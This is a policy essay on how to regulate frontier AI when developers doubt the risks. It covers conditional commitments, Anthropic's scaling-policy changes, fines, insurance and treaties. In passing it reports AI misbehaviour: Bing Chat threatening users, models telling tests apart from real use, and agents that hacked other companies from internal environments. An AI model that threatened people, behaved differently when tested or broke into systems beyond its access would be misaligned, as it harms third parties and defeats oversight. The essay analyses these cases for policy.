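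Honest people say the same things when the evidence really is thin, so the resemblance proves less than it seems to. The argument is stronger on where evidence comes from. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what they can easily measure, and many work for or take money from the companies a rule would bind. Officials who wait for evidence to accumulate will mostly see what companies chose to release.

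Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules would improve the understanding.

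Casper and colleagues are closer to their opponents on evidence-gathering rules than their tone suggests. They mainly criticize a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, which asks for a high standard of evidence only where policy is "highly committal" and also calls for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues object that the article gives regulators no specific role in these measures, that its milestones are too vague for anyone to tell when they have been met, and that five of its authors did not disclose their ties to companies.

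### What developers would have to do

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* lists fifteen goals for regulation. The first is for governments to set up institutes that study AI risks. Most of the others would require developers to document what they do. Developers would register their most advanced systems, describe the systems' intended uses and the computing power used for them, and assess the risks both internally and through outside assessors. They would also document their security, their plans for reducing risk and any procedure for shutting a system down, then monitor systems after release and report serious incidents. The public would see redacted versions of these documents, and the authorities would see complete ones. The remaining goals are to protect whistleblowers, label AI-generated content, and let courts compare a defendant's documentation with that of its peers.

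Casper and colleagues checked seven governments against the list in February 2025. The table counts their verdicts.

| Government | Adopted | Partly adopted | Only proposed | Absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
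| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The only goal that the United States, Canada and Britain adopted was to create an institute to study the evidence. They did not require developers to give these institutes any evidence. Some jurisdictions have since passed disclosure laws.

These rules emphasize paperwork because companies otherwise have a legal incentive to avoid it. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opposing attorney can show the document to a jury. Ford lost a well-known case, *Grimshaw v. Ford*, partly because of what its staff had written. A company that investigates a danger can therefore end up worse off in court than one that never looked. Requiring the investigation by law makes failing to investigate an offence, which matters most for strategic doubters.

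Developers might object that these duties are burdensome or prepare the ground for tougher rules. Casper and colleagues answer the first objection by pointing out that leading developers have already promised to do much of what the duties require. They answer the second by arguing that tougher rules would follow only if the information persuaded people, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information. That is a fair reply to someone who trusts officials to read the results sensibly, but it will be less comforting to a sceptic who expects them to panic over an ambiguous test. The duties are also less neutral than Casper and colleagues suggest when they call them "fully risk-agnostic", because somebody has to decide which risks a risk assessment covers. A developer that considers loss of control to be science fiction will resent paying to study it, though much less than it would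 resent a ban.

A harder problem is that testing duties may be weak without a power to refuse approval. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes companies test a drug and then decides from the results whether they may sell it. The companies test more than they otherwise would because the agency is harder to satisfy than their own managers. They also behave well because they will need approval for the next drug. Without the veto, a developer has more reason to choose easy tests and do them cheaply. But sceptics object to the veto because it treats a product as dangerous until the regulator is satisfied. Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that the drug model would transfer easily to AI. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often it does.

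*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts prediction and historical experience as evidence, alongside observed harm. It recommends that third parties verify what companies claim, citing energy companies whose internal documents described climate risks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would go further and combine outside testing with a government power to block risky training.

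Gathering evidence can also favour whoever has the most of it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in public comments to American agencies, describes information capture, in which companies gain control of a decision through the volume and complexity of what they submit. A regulator with ten staff and ten thousand pages of test results may depend on the developer to explain them, so rules that gather evidence need a budget for people who can check it.

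### An attempt at a shared assessment

Test results persuade doubters only if they trust whoever interprets them. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, commissioned the largest attempt at a shared interpretation, now in its second edition as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel. Those countries included China but not the United States.

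Bengio and colleagues call the regulator's problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so officials may entrench useless or harmful rules if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. The researchers recommend no policies. From evidence published before December 2025, they concluded that AI systems could not yet escape human control, the most disputed hazard, but were improving in relevant abilities, such as working autonomously.

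Some leading sceptics took part, including Sayash Kapoor, who belonged to the writing group, and Arvind Narayanan, who was a senior adviser, though according to a disclaimer the text doesn't necessarily represent any contributor's views. People who disagree about what to do can evidently work on a common description of the evidence. It probably helped that nobody had to agree on a response. Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share standards of evidence and advise several governments at once. Such a network can be influential, but the government of the country with the most advanced developers put nobody on this panel. The United Nations has set up its own scientific panel, whose first report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

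### Agreeing in advance on a restriction

Unlike an assessment alone, a conditional rule, or if-then commitment, requires someone to act on the findings. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) urged the major AI companies to adopt such commitments while governments finished writing regulations.

To write such a rule, the parties first name a capability or an event, for example that a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Then they agree on a test, including who runs it, how hard the testers try to draw out the capability, and what result counts. Last, they fix the response, such as requiring the developer to withhold the model until the developer can block dangerous requests and protect the model from theft. They have to do this before anyone knows the result, because afterwards each side will judge the test by whether the result favours them.

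OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 roughly followed this plan. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes how the model's results put it in OpenAI's "High" category for cyber risk, and how the company then added safeguards, started a trusted-access programme and published the scores.

A conditional rule doesn't require the parties to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. That matters because weeks of argument barely changed either side's estimate in the forecasting project described earlier. Such a rule also partly meets Kapoor and Narayanan's demand that advocates of restriction say where they would stop.

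An example with invented figures shows what each side gets. A restriction would cost $1 billion and, if the hazard is real, prevent $100 billion of damage. A sceptic puts the chance that the hazard is real at 0.1% and a believer puts it at 20%. The test costs $5 million. It catches a real hazard nine times in ten, and it gives a false alarm one time in a hundred when there is no hazard. For the sceptic, the chance that the restriction ever applies is

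0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ 1.1%

The sceptic therefore expects the conditional rule to cost about $16 million, including the test, whereas restricting now would certainly cost $1 billion. By the same calculation, the believer sees an 18.8% chance that the restriction will apply, and so expects the rule to cost $193 million and avoid $18 billion of expected damage. The believer would still prefer to restrict now, which would avoid $20 billion, but the conditional rule provides most of that benefit if the restriction comes in time. A strategic doubter who privately agrees with the believer also expects the rule to cost $193 million, and so has much more reason to fight it than a sincere doubter does.

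Nearly all of the sceptic's $16 million expected cost comes from the test and false alarms. If the false-alarm rate were 10%, the expected cost would be about $106 million. A sceptic should therefore push hard for a test that rarely raises false alarms, and a believer for one that rarely misses a hazard. Raising a given test's threshold for an alarm helps the sceptic and hurts the believer, so their disagreement about the hazard leads them to disagree about the test.

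### How conditional rules have failed

Anthropic has the longest record with conditional rules for AI. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising stricter safeguards if its models crossed certain thresholds, and eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to make staff hurry to build the safeguards, because falling short would be embarrassing. This worked to some extent. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop filters against chemical and biological weapons requests, which it switched on in May 2025.

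Anthropic also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade others of the danger, but it reports that this mostly did not happen. Once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies end. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway because it believes in the hazard, but a company that doubts the hazard could decide from the same result that safeguards were unnecessary.

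Tests for loss of control are in a worse state. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds existing methods too crude to determine the level at which an ability becomes a realistic threat, and notes that thresholds for single abilities can miss the danger of several in combination. In November 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether a threshold of this kind, which concerned AI doubling the pace of AI progress, had been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two of the company's documents. In one, dated 9 November, Anthropic said its newest model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In the other, a filing for investors made the next day, it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that the two are consistent, because the first concerns a single model and the second the company's overall progress.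 But if the developer can reasonably give both answers in two days, an outsider can easily dispute whether the threshold has been met.

Companies also set different risk thresholds. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a cybersecurity test in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in two. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Mythos Preview triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which had no threshold for cyber risk. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a developer has crossed one of its own thresholds, and proposes that states harmonise, verify and enforce these commitments.

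#### Not looking, and moving the line

If finding a hazard triggers a costly response, a developer has a reason not to find it. Under Anthropic's old policy, meeting a high threshold could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company cited the resulting incentive not to declare a threshold met as a reason for rewriting the policy. A developer that sincerely doubts the hazard also has little reason to spend money searching for it. Even diligent testers can miss a dangerous ability because, as Bengio and colleagues note, AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

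In February 2026 Anthropic removed language from its Responsible Scaling Policy implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It argued that pausing unilaterally would let less careful rivals take the lead. The promise had been weaker than many people thought. A footnote let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders nonetheless saw a broken commitment. Williams and Freund came to think that an honest retreat was better than a promise nobody would keep, but they feared that other companies would use it as an excuse.

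The new policy also changed the threshold for AI that does AI research. Previously, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had made the risks acceptable if a model could do all the work of one of its entry-level researchers. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of progress into one. The table of contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a further update to the remaining threshold.

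Some revision of thresholds is sensible. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind expects thresholds to change as society adapts and developers learn more, and a rule that nobody could correct would worry sceptics most. But outsiders may be unable to tell a correction from an evasion, especially when a company changes a threshold as its models approach it. It would help if each change needed approval from someone who doesn't bear the burden of the response.

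Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Nine months earlier, it had dropped its promise to pause. The company's beliefs about the risk seem to have mattered more than the wording of its policy, so its example is little help in regulating companies that doubt the risk.

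#### Harm before the warning

A conditional rule is also useless if the harm comes before the test. Many tests are meant to inform a decision about release, but Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked into other companies in 2026 did so from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. A rule that applied only at release would have missed them. Testing during training would catch more, but it would cost the developer more and intrude further on its research. Hiscott and colleagues also report that the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models. Secrecy may keep developers from training their models to the test, but doubters are unlikely to accept the result of a test they can't examine.

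### Recombinant DNA

Biologists followed a similar sequence in the 1970s, but began with the restriction. Researchers had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that this work might make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or move cancer-causing genes into harmless microbes. Nobody had shown that either would happen. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop such research until someone had assessed the risks. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the request received considerable support.

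In February 1975 a larger group, almost all of them life scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They recommended extending the pause and proposed a framework for assessing experiments and containing the risky ones. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on these proposals for the scientists it funded. From 1978 the NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages, as experience gave little support to the early fears, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most of the experiments.

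Funding cannot fully explain why the scientists complied, because the pause began two years before the NIH attached any guidelines to its grants. Funding probably mattered more after 1976, when a laboratory that broke the rules risked losing it. The guidelines didn't bind companies that took no NIH money.

Berg's circle may have followed the rules because they had written them, but most of the researchers who stopped work in 1974 had not written any. Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, also suggest that researchers need not write rules themselves to follow them. The mayor called a public hearing on the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, and a local board then met twice a week through the autumn, under threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules. Scientists explained their experiments, and residents asked for more than the NIH required, including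 a biohazards committee and regular inspections. The city passed its ordinance in February 1977. Researchers worked under these stricter rules, which they had helped to shape but did not control, and Cambridge became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

The third explanation, that scientists expected the rules to loosen, fits the pause best. Berg's group asked for a delay until the risks were assessed, and a researcher who thought the danger imaginary could expect the assessment to end the delay. But scientists may refuse even a short delay. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that colleagues stop publishing on nuclear fission, and they refused because they wanted credit for their discoveries. Szilard then suggested that journals record the date of each paper but delay publishing it, so that scientists would still get credit, and some journals agreed.

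The biologists are an imperfect guide to people who disbelieve in a hazard, because the leading ones were worried. David Baltimore, one of Berg's group, recalled of certain experiments that "we didn't want to see them done at all". The biologists also had less at stake than a company with billions invested in its next model. But the guidelines provided a way to relax restrictions, whereas the AI commitments described above mostly specify only the findings that would tighten safeguards. A sceptic who expects the tests to find nothing would have more reason to sign if several years of clean results ended some of the duties.

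## The case that incentives can stand in for belief

A regulator can also make compliance worthwhile for a sceptic without changing the sceptic's mind. The owner of an office building may think sprinklers are a waste of money and install them anyway, because no insurer will cover the building otherwise. American fire codes work mainly this way, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Argument rarely changes p in the compliance condition set out earlier, so the regulator changes the costs, penalties and commercial gains instead.

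### When the developer is more optimistic than the regulator

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) presents an economic model of this disagreement. One developer can sell an AI product to N identical households over two periods. Each user benefits but also does a little harm to everyone, for instance by making fraud easier, and nobody knows how much harm. The developer can start with a trial on a limited number of users, then withdraw the product in the second period. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the product is. The developer expects less harm than the regulator does, and neither can persuade the other to change its starting view.

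Without regulation, the developer counts only the harm it expects to suffer itself. Economists' usual remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. Suppose the developer pays after the harm occurs. Leaving out a constant, its expected payoff is then

social welfare + (N + 1) × (h_s − h_d) × μ

where social welfare is by the regulator's estimate, μ is the number of users, h_s is the harm the regulator expects each user to do to each person, and h_d is the developer's estimate of the same thing. If the two estimates agree, the second term vanishes and the developer does what the regulator would want. If the developer expects less harm, it releases some products that the regulator would hold back. A developer that expects no harm always releases.

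The regulator could instead collect the tax in advance, based on its own estimate. The developer's optimism then no longer lowers the tax, but it still raises the value the developer places on a trial. An optimist expects the trial to go well and lead to a profitable full release, so it runs the trial on too many people. The regulator could correct this by charging optimists more, but it can't observe what developers believe, and they would all claim to be pessimists.

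Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage policy. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it caps the number of users in a trial, looks at the results, and either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. Every developer in the model wants to sell to more people than the cap allows, so each sells exactly up to the cap, and the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them believes.

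An example with invented figures, in millions of dollars, shows how the policies differ. There are two periods, which count equally. In each, full release is worth 100 to users, and the developer collects all of it as revenue. The regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the product is harmful, in which case full release does 1,000 of damage per period. A pessimistic developer agrees, while an optimistic one puts the chance at 1%. Neither developer bears any of the damage. A trial on a share of the public brings in that share of the revenue and, if the product is harmful, does that share of the damage. The chance that the trial reveals whether the product is harmful is the square root of the share, so a trial on a quarter of the public has a 50% chance.

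| Policy | Optimist's first step | Pessimist's first step | Social value with the optimist, by the regulator's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | Full release | Full release | −200 |
| Developer pays for damage afterwards | Full release | Trial on 16% | −20 |
| Developer pays the regulator's estimate in advance | Trial on 24.5% | Trial on 16% | 15.1 |
| Regulator caps the trial, then decides | Trial on 16% | Trial on 16% | 16 |

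When developers pay only after the harm, the optimist expects damages of just 10 against revenue of 100, so it releases to everyone. With these figures, most of the trouble comes from collecting the money afterwards, and charging in advance does almost as well as the cap. It falls slightly short because shrinking the optimist's trial to 16% would require raising the charge for full release from 200 to about 224, an increase the optimist could avoid by claiming to share the regulator's fears.

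In an earlier version of the model, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2023) concluded that compulsory testing plus liability is enough when testing is cheap. In the 2025 version, making developers pay for harm afterwards also works if they agree with the regulator about the risk. The case for giving the regulator a power of approval therefore depends heavily on developers disagreeing with it.

The policy is "optimal" by the regulator's beliefs, which Guerreiro and colleagues use to measure welfare. The optimistic developer in the example expects to earn about 56 under the cap and 200 without it, and sees no benefit in return. A trial on 16% of the public has a 60% chance of being inconclusive, in which case the product stays off the market. The policy makes this developer act as the regulator wants, but also gives it plenty of reason to lobby against the rule or evade it, and the model leaves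 out both responses.

The model also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users. This is reasonable for fraud or political polarisation, but a single user could build a pathogen, and the agents that hacked into other companies in 2026 did so from internal environments. In the 2026 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles consider a release that nobody can reverse. A trial is then useless, and the regulator has to allow or forbid the product at the start. Publishing an open-weight model is close to this case.

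Limited releases do happen. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026. They recall that when they first presented the paper, people often found it implausible that a company would limit a release to learn about risks to society. But Anthropic's behaviour is again weak evidence of how a sceptical company would act.

### Fines and inspections

A fine can get a developer that doubts the risk to comply because the regulator punishes the breach whether or not harm follows. The sceptical firm in the first example would comply only if the expected fine exceeded $29.5 million. If inspectors caught one breach in fifty, the actual fine would have to exceed about $1.5 billion, far above the $1 million cap on penalties in California's 2025 frontier AI law.

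The evidence that punishment deters companies is mixed. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 58 studies of corporate crime. When governments used a single type of measure, only regulatory policy, such as inspection programmes, significantly deterred companies, and not in every kind of study. Combinations of measures had a more consistent effect. CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence* describes a related review in which punitive sanctions had no significant effect on companies across ten studies. But Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one more fine for pollution violations raised compliance much more than one more inspection.

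The studies' methods may explain part of the conflict. The ten studies of punitive sanctions were cross-sectional, meaning they compared companies at one point in time. Companies that break more rules also receive more punishment, which can hide a deterrent effect in such a comparison. The results on inspections and fines also conflict less than they appear to. Shimshack and Ward compared adding one fine with adding one inspection in a system that already had both. A regulator that never inspects has few breaches to fine. In *In Search of Donald Campbell*, a comment on the meta-analysis, John Braithwaite considers inspections particularly important because they detect offences.

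Heavier fines also give companies more reason to hide breaches or to do only what the inspector checks. If most companies responded this way, recorded violations would fall while pollution continued. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, reviewed the research and found that enforcement significantly reduces emissions as well as violations, which is good evidence that companies change their conduct and not only their records. But an inspector can measure a factory's emissions without trusting its owner, and no comparable instrument exists for measuring a dangerous ability in an AI model.

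### Liability and insurance

A sceptic discounts the threat of strict liability, as the optimist in the table did, because a developer pays only if the harm occurs, and the sceptic thinks that is very unlikely. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* suggests punitive damages for harms larger than a company can pay for. These would have little effect on a sceptic if courts awarded them only after a catastrophe, because the sceptic would discount them in the same way, but they would matter more if courts could also award them after smaller accidents, which the sceptic does expect.

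Compulsory insurance replaces the firm's estimate of the risk with an insurer's. Suppose the law makes the sceptical firm buy $5 billion of cover. The insurer puts the chance of a claim at 1% and, ignoring overheads, charges $50 million a year. It offers to charge $5 million if the firm takes precautions costing $40 million. The firm thinks both premiums are far too high, but the precautions and the lower premium together cost $45 million, which is less than $50 million, so it takes the precautions.

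Such a firm would not buy the cover voluntarily. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author Cristian Trout works for an AI insurer, notes that overconfident people tend to buy too little insurance. Competition makes this worse, because the company willing to build the most powerful agents fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Companies can't correct their estimates of a rare catastrophe through experience, as they can with frequent accidents. The largest companies could also avoid an outside insurer's judgement by using a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout would bar captives and have the leading developers insure their catastrophic risks with a single specialised insurer, preferably one they own themselves.

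Nuclear power is the main precedent. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and adjusts premiums according to what it finds. An earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), limits the argument to catastrophes small enough to insure. Insurance also depends on liability, as the Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) point out, because an insurer that will never have to pay for the harm has no reason to charge for the risk.

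It is less clear that insurers know more about AI risk than developers do. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) examines insurance against cyberattacks. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers had little data, and a surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took them by surprise. Insurers judged their clients' security from questionnaires and set most premiums by revenue or industry. In the example above, an insurer that couldn't distinguish a careful firm from a careless one would charge both the same, and the sceptic would save its $40 million.

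Schwarcz and Wolff also found that cyber insurers brought lawyers into investigations early, to shield the findings from future lawsuits. This protects a client from liability without making an attack less likely. It also destroys some of the evidence that insurers need to work out which precautions help.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more favourable, and credits insurers' nervousness about cyberattacks with helping to make multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) standard. Both accounts can be right, because insurers can spread a simple precaution that they can ask about in a questionnaire even if they can't assess a company's security as a whole. Developers and insurers have agreed on few such precautions against catastrophic AI risk.

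Developers may not be able to get cover anyway. CSIS reports that by April 2026 American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million, and OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of cover. If no insurer will sell a developer the cover the law requires, the requirement becomes a ban, which a sceptic would resent far more than a premium. American nuclear operators once faced the same problem, and Trout notes that the government had to push insurers into the market before they began to model the risk seriously.

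### Payments and access to markets

A subsidy lowers the cost of complying, so a company that doesn't believe in the hazard has less reason to resist. In a footnote to their model, Guerreiro and colleagues show that a subsidy could achieve the same result as their cap. The regulator would pay only developers that ran a trial of the right size, using enough public money that even the most optimistic would accept.

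Payments give companies a reason to exaggerate their doubts. In the first example, the sceptic would comply for a little over $9.5 million and the believer for nothing. If the regulator paid each firm what it claimed to need, the believer would pose as a sceptic. Paying both firms a flat $10 million for the same conduct removes either firm's reason to pretend, but half the money goes to a firm that didn't need it. The industry as a whole can still gain by sounding hard to persuade before the regulator sets the rate.

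A government can also refuse to buy AI from developers that don't follow its rules. If a contract would bring a sceptical developer $60 million in profit and the rules cost $40 million, the developer will follow them. This gives no incentive to a developer that doesn't want the contract, and one that does may follow the rules only for the version it sells to the government.

Denying access to an entire market is a stronger measure. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to deny liability insurance to tankers carrying Iranian crude oil. Nearly all major oil ports require this insurance, so the tankers could not unload, and Iran's exports plummeted, according to CSIS. The sanctions worked whether or not shipowners agreed with them, because the sanctioning governments could cut off something the ships needed in almost every port. Few governments could do that to a frontier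 developer. A rule can also attract companies by creating a market for something they sell, as happened with DuPont's substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals.

### Getting doubtful countries to join

Countries can use trade in a similar way to make a treaty worth joining. Suppose eleven countries of equal size are considering a treaty on AI development whose rules would cost each member $10 billion. Members stop trading AI chips and services with outsiders, and every trading relationship this breaks costs each side $2 billion. A sceptical country sees no safety benefit. The table gives its payoff in billions of dollars.

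| Other countries in the treaty | Sceptic joins | Sceptic stays out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −30 | 0 |
| 5 | −20 | −10 |
| 7 | −16 | −14 |
| 8 | −14 | −16 |
| 10 | −10 | −20 |

Once eight others have joined, the sceptic is better off joining too, even though its view of the hazard has not changed. Getting the first eight to join is the difficulty. Suppose a country that believes in the hazard values the treaty's safety benefit at $3 billion for each member, including itself. If it joined alone, it would lose $27 billion.

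A minimum-participation clause solves this problem by delaying all the obligations, including the trade limits, until enough countries have ratified. If the treaty requires nine, a believer can ratify early without risk. Once nine believers have ratified, each gains $13 billion, and the two sceptics join to avoid losing their trade. The ozone treaty's trade clauses put similar pressure on countries outside it.

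Trade limits can enlarge a coalition, but the treaty still needs enough believers to start it. With only five believers, each would lose $7 billion by starting it without others. Sceptics would not make up the shortfall, because they do best if the treaty never begins, so a sceptic whose ratification would bring it into force should refuse.

Members also have to carry out a threat that costs them money, and real countries are unequal. If the United States stayed out, members that gave up American chips and models might lose more than the United States did. A participation clause that required the leading AI countries to ratify would protect members from being undercut, but would also give each of those countries a veto. Customs officers also can't stop someone from downloading a model the way they can hold a shipment of chips.

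### When the enforcing government is the sceptic

A government may join the treaty to protect its trade and then do little to enforce it at home. Shimshack (2014), in *The Economics of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, writes that without monitoring and enforcement, environmental laws are "largely nonbinding guidance". Insurers, courts and foreign customers can do some of the enforcing instead. But insurers depend on liability law, which a sceptical legislature can weaken, and foreign governments need some way to inspect another country's laboratories.

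Some companies would probably comply anyway. Alm and Shimshack, in *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, also conclude that deterrence can't explain all compliance. A sceptical government may also enforce a rule for its own reasons. CSIS notes that the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. Those restrictions are a reason to expect enforcement against hacking, but not against loss of human control.

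## The case that fair procedure earns obedience from those who disagree

Incentives work on a sceptic only while inspectors visit, insurers check and customers keep insisting. A regulator could rely less on incentives if sceptics obeyed because they thought the regulator had the right to give orders. The compliance condition represents this belief as L, the weight a firm gives to a rule's legitimacy.

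The psychologist Tom Tyler gave the best-known account of how an authority earns this kind of obedience in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Tyler argued that people will follow rules they dislike if they think the authority is legitimate, and that they judge its legitimacy largely by how it treats them. *The relationship between political procedural justice and attitudes toward the political system* (Gulevich, Borovikova and Rodionova, 2024) lists what Tyler thinks people look for: a voice in decisions that affect them, a neutral decision-maker, respectful treatment, and some sign that the authority cares about their interests. An authority can provide all of this and still rule against them. Psychologists call this kind of treatment procedural justice, as opposed to the fairness of the result.

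Researchers disagree about why a hearing matters to the person who loses. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who studied trials in the 1970s, thought people value a hearing because it may get them a better result. Tyler and Allan Lind pointed out that people also care about courtesy, which can't change the result. They suggested that people take fair treatment as a sign that they are respected members of a group they care about. If Thibaut and Walker are right, a company that doubts a hazard will lose interest in hearings once it learns that they never change the rule. If Tyler and Lind are right, it will still value them somewhat, but probably only if it sees the regulator as representing a community it belongs to.

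### Evidence from policing and politics

A 2019 meta-analysis tested Tyler's argument by combining 64 studies with 95 samples. People who felt fairly treated were more likely to think the authority legitimate, and people who thought it legitimate were more likely to obey the law. Both links held in the longitudinal studies, which followed the same people over time. The direct link between fair treatment and obedience, setting legitimacy aside, was weak, and the longitudinal studies could not establish it.

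This fits Tyler's theory fairly well, since the theory holds that fair treatment works by leading people to see the authority as legitimate. But it suggests that a hearing will do little to change someone's conduct if it doesn't change their opinion of the authority. The causes could also run partly the other way, because people who break the law may come to resent the police for catching them.

A later meta-analysis of 123 policing studies, covering about 200,000 people, found that people who feel fairly treated by the police see them as more legitimate, partly because they identify more with the police or with the community the police represent. A state seems unlikely to identify in this way with a foreign government that wants to restrict its laboratories.

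Gulevich and colleagues studied politics instead, combining 69 samples totalling 50,814 respondents. People who thought procedures were fair had better opinions of politicians and institutions, under both democratic and authoritarian governments. The link was stronger for opinions of institutions and the political system than for opinions of particular procedures and decisions. Fair procedure could still encourage obedience, because a doubter who supports an institution may obey a decision he thinks foolish. But the researchers measured attitudes, not obedience, and the results varied a lot between studies.

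Most of this research concerns individuals dealing with the police, courts or government. Polite treatment by an official may not impress a company's lawyers, shareholders or board.

### Skippers who doubt the quotas

Fishing is a closer case because fishers run businesses, catch limits cost them money, and many reject the stock assessments (scientists' estimates of fish numbers) on which the limits depend. *Observability and Stakeholder Conflict in Resources Management* (2024) cites a New England survey in which only 7% of fishers thought the science behind management decisions was accurate.

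Hatcher, Jaffry and colleagues, in *Factors affecting compliance with fishery regulations*, interviewed 69 skippers in one region of England in the winter of 1997–98. All had boats over ten metres long and fished under quotas. Eighteen said they had kept to their quotas in the previous year, 50 admitted exceeding them, and one refused to discuss his record. Twenty of those 50 put the excess at a quarter or more. Skippers hid the extra fish by falsifying their landing declarations.

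| Share of skippers who | Kept to quota (18) | Exceeded quota (50) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thought quotas conserve fish | 28% | 12% |
| Thought inspectors choose vessels fairly | 78% | 84% |
| Put the chance of being caught at 25% or more | 44% | 28% |
| Said most or all similar skippers usually comply | 89% | 38% |
| Thought skippers should obey even ineffective quotas | 39% | 26% |
| Thought skippers should obey even unfair quotas | 56% | 24% |

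Thirteen of the 18 skippers who obeyed did not believe that quotas conserve fish, so people can obey a rule they doubt. The skippers who broke the rules had no complaint about the inspectors and rated them at least as fair as the others did, so fair enforcement alone evidently wasn't enough to make them comply.

The largest gap in the table concerns whether other skippers obey the rules. People seem much more willing to obey a rule they doubt if their competitors obey it too, although someone who breaks a rule also has a reason to say that everyone does. In their statistical model, Hatcher and colleagues also found that skippers who thought they were more likely to be caught were significantly less likely to exceed their quotas.

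Kuperan and Sutinen had earlier surveyed Malaysian fishers about rules that keep boats out of certain zones. According to Hatcher and colleagues, the pair concluded in their 1995 study that costs and benefits could not fully explain who complied, and that non-monetary factors also mattered. Kuperan and others later surveyed fishers in the Philippines, Indonesia and Malaysia, and found that violations varied with fishers' moral development, their peers' compliance and the chance of detection and conviction.

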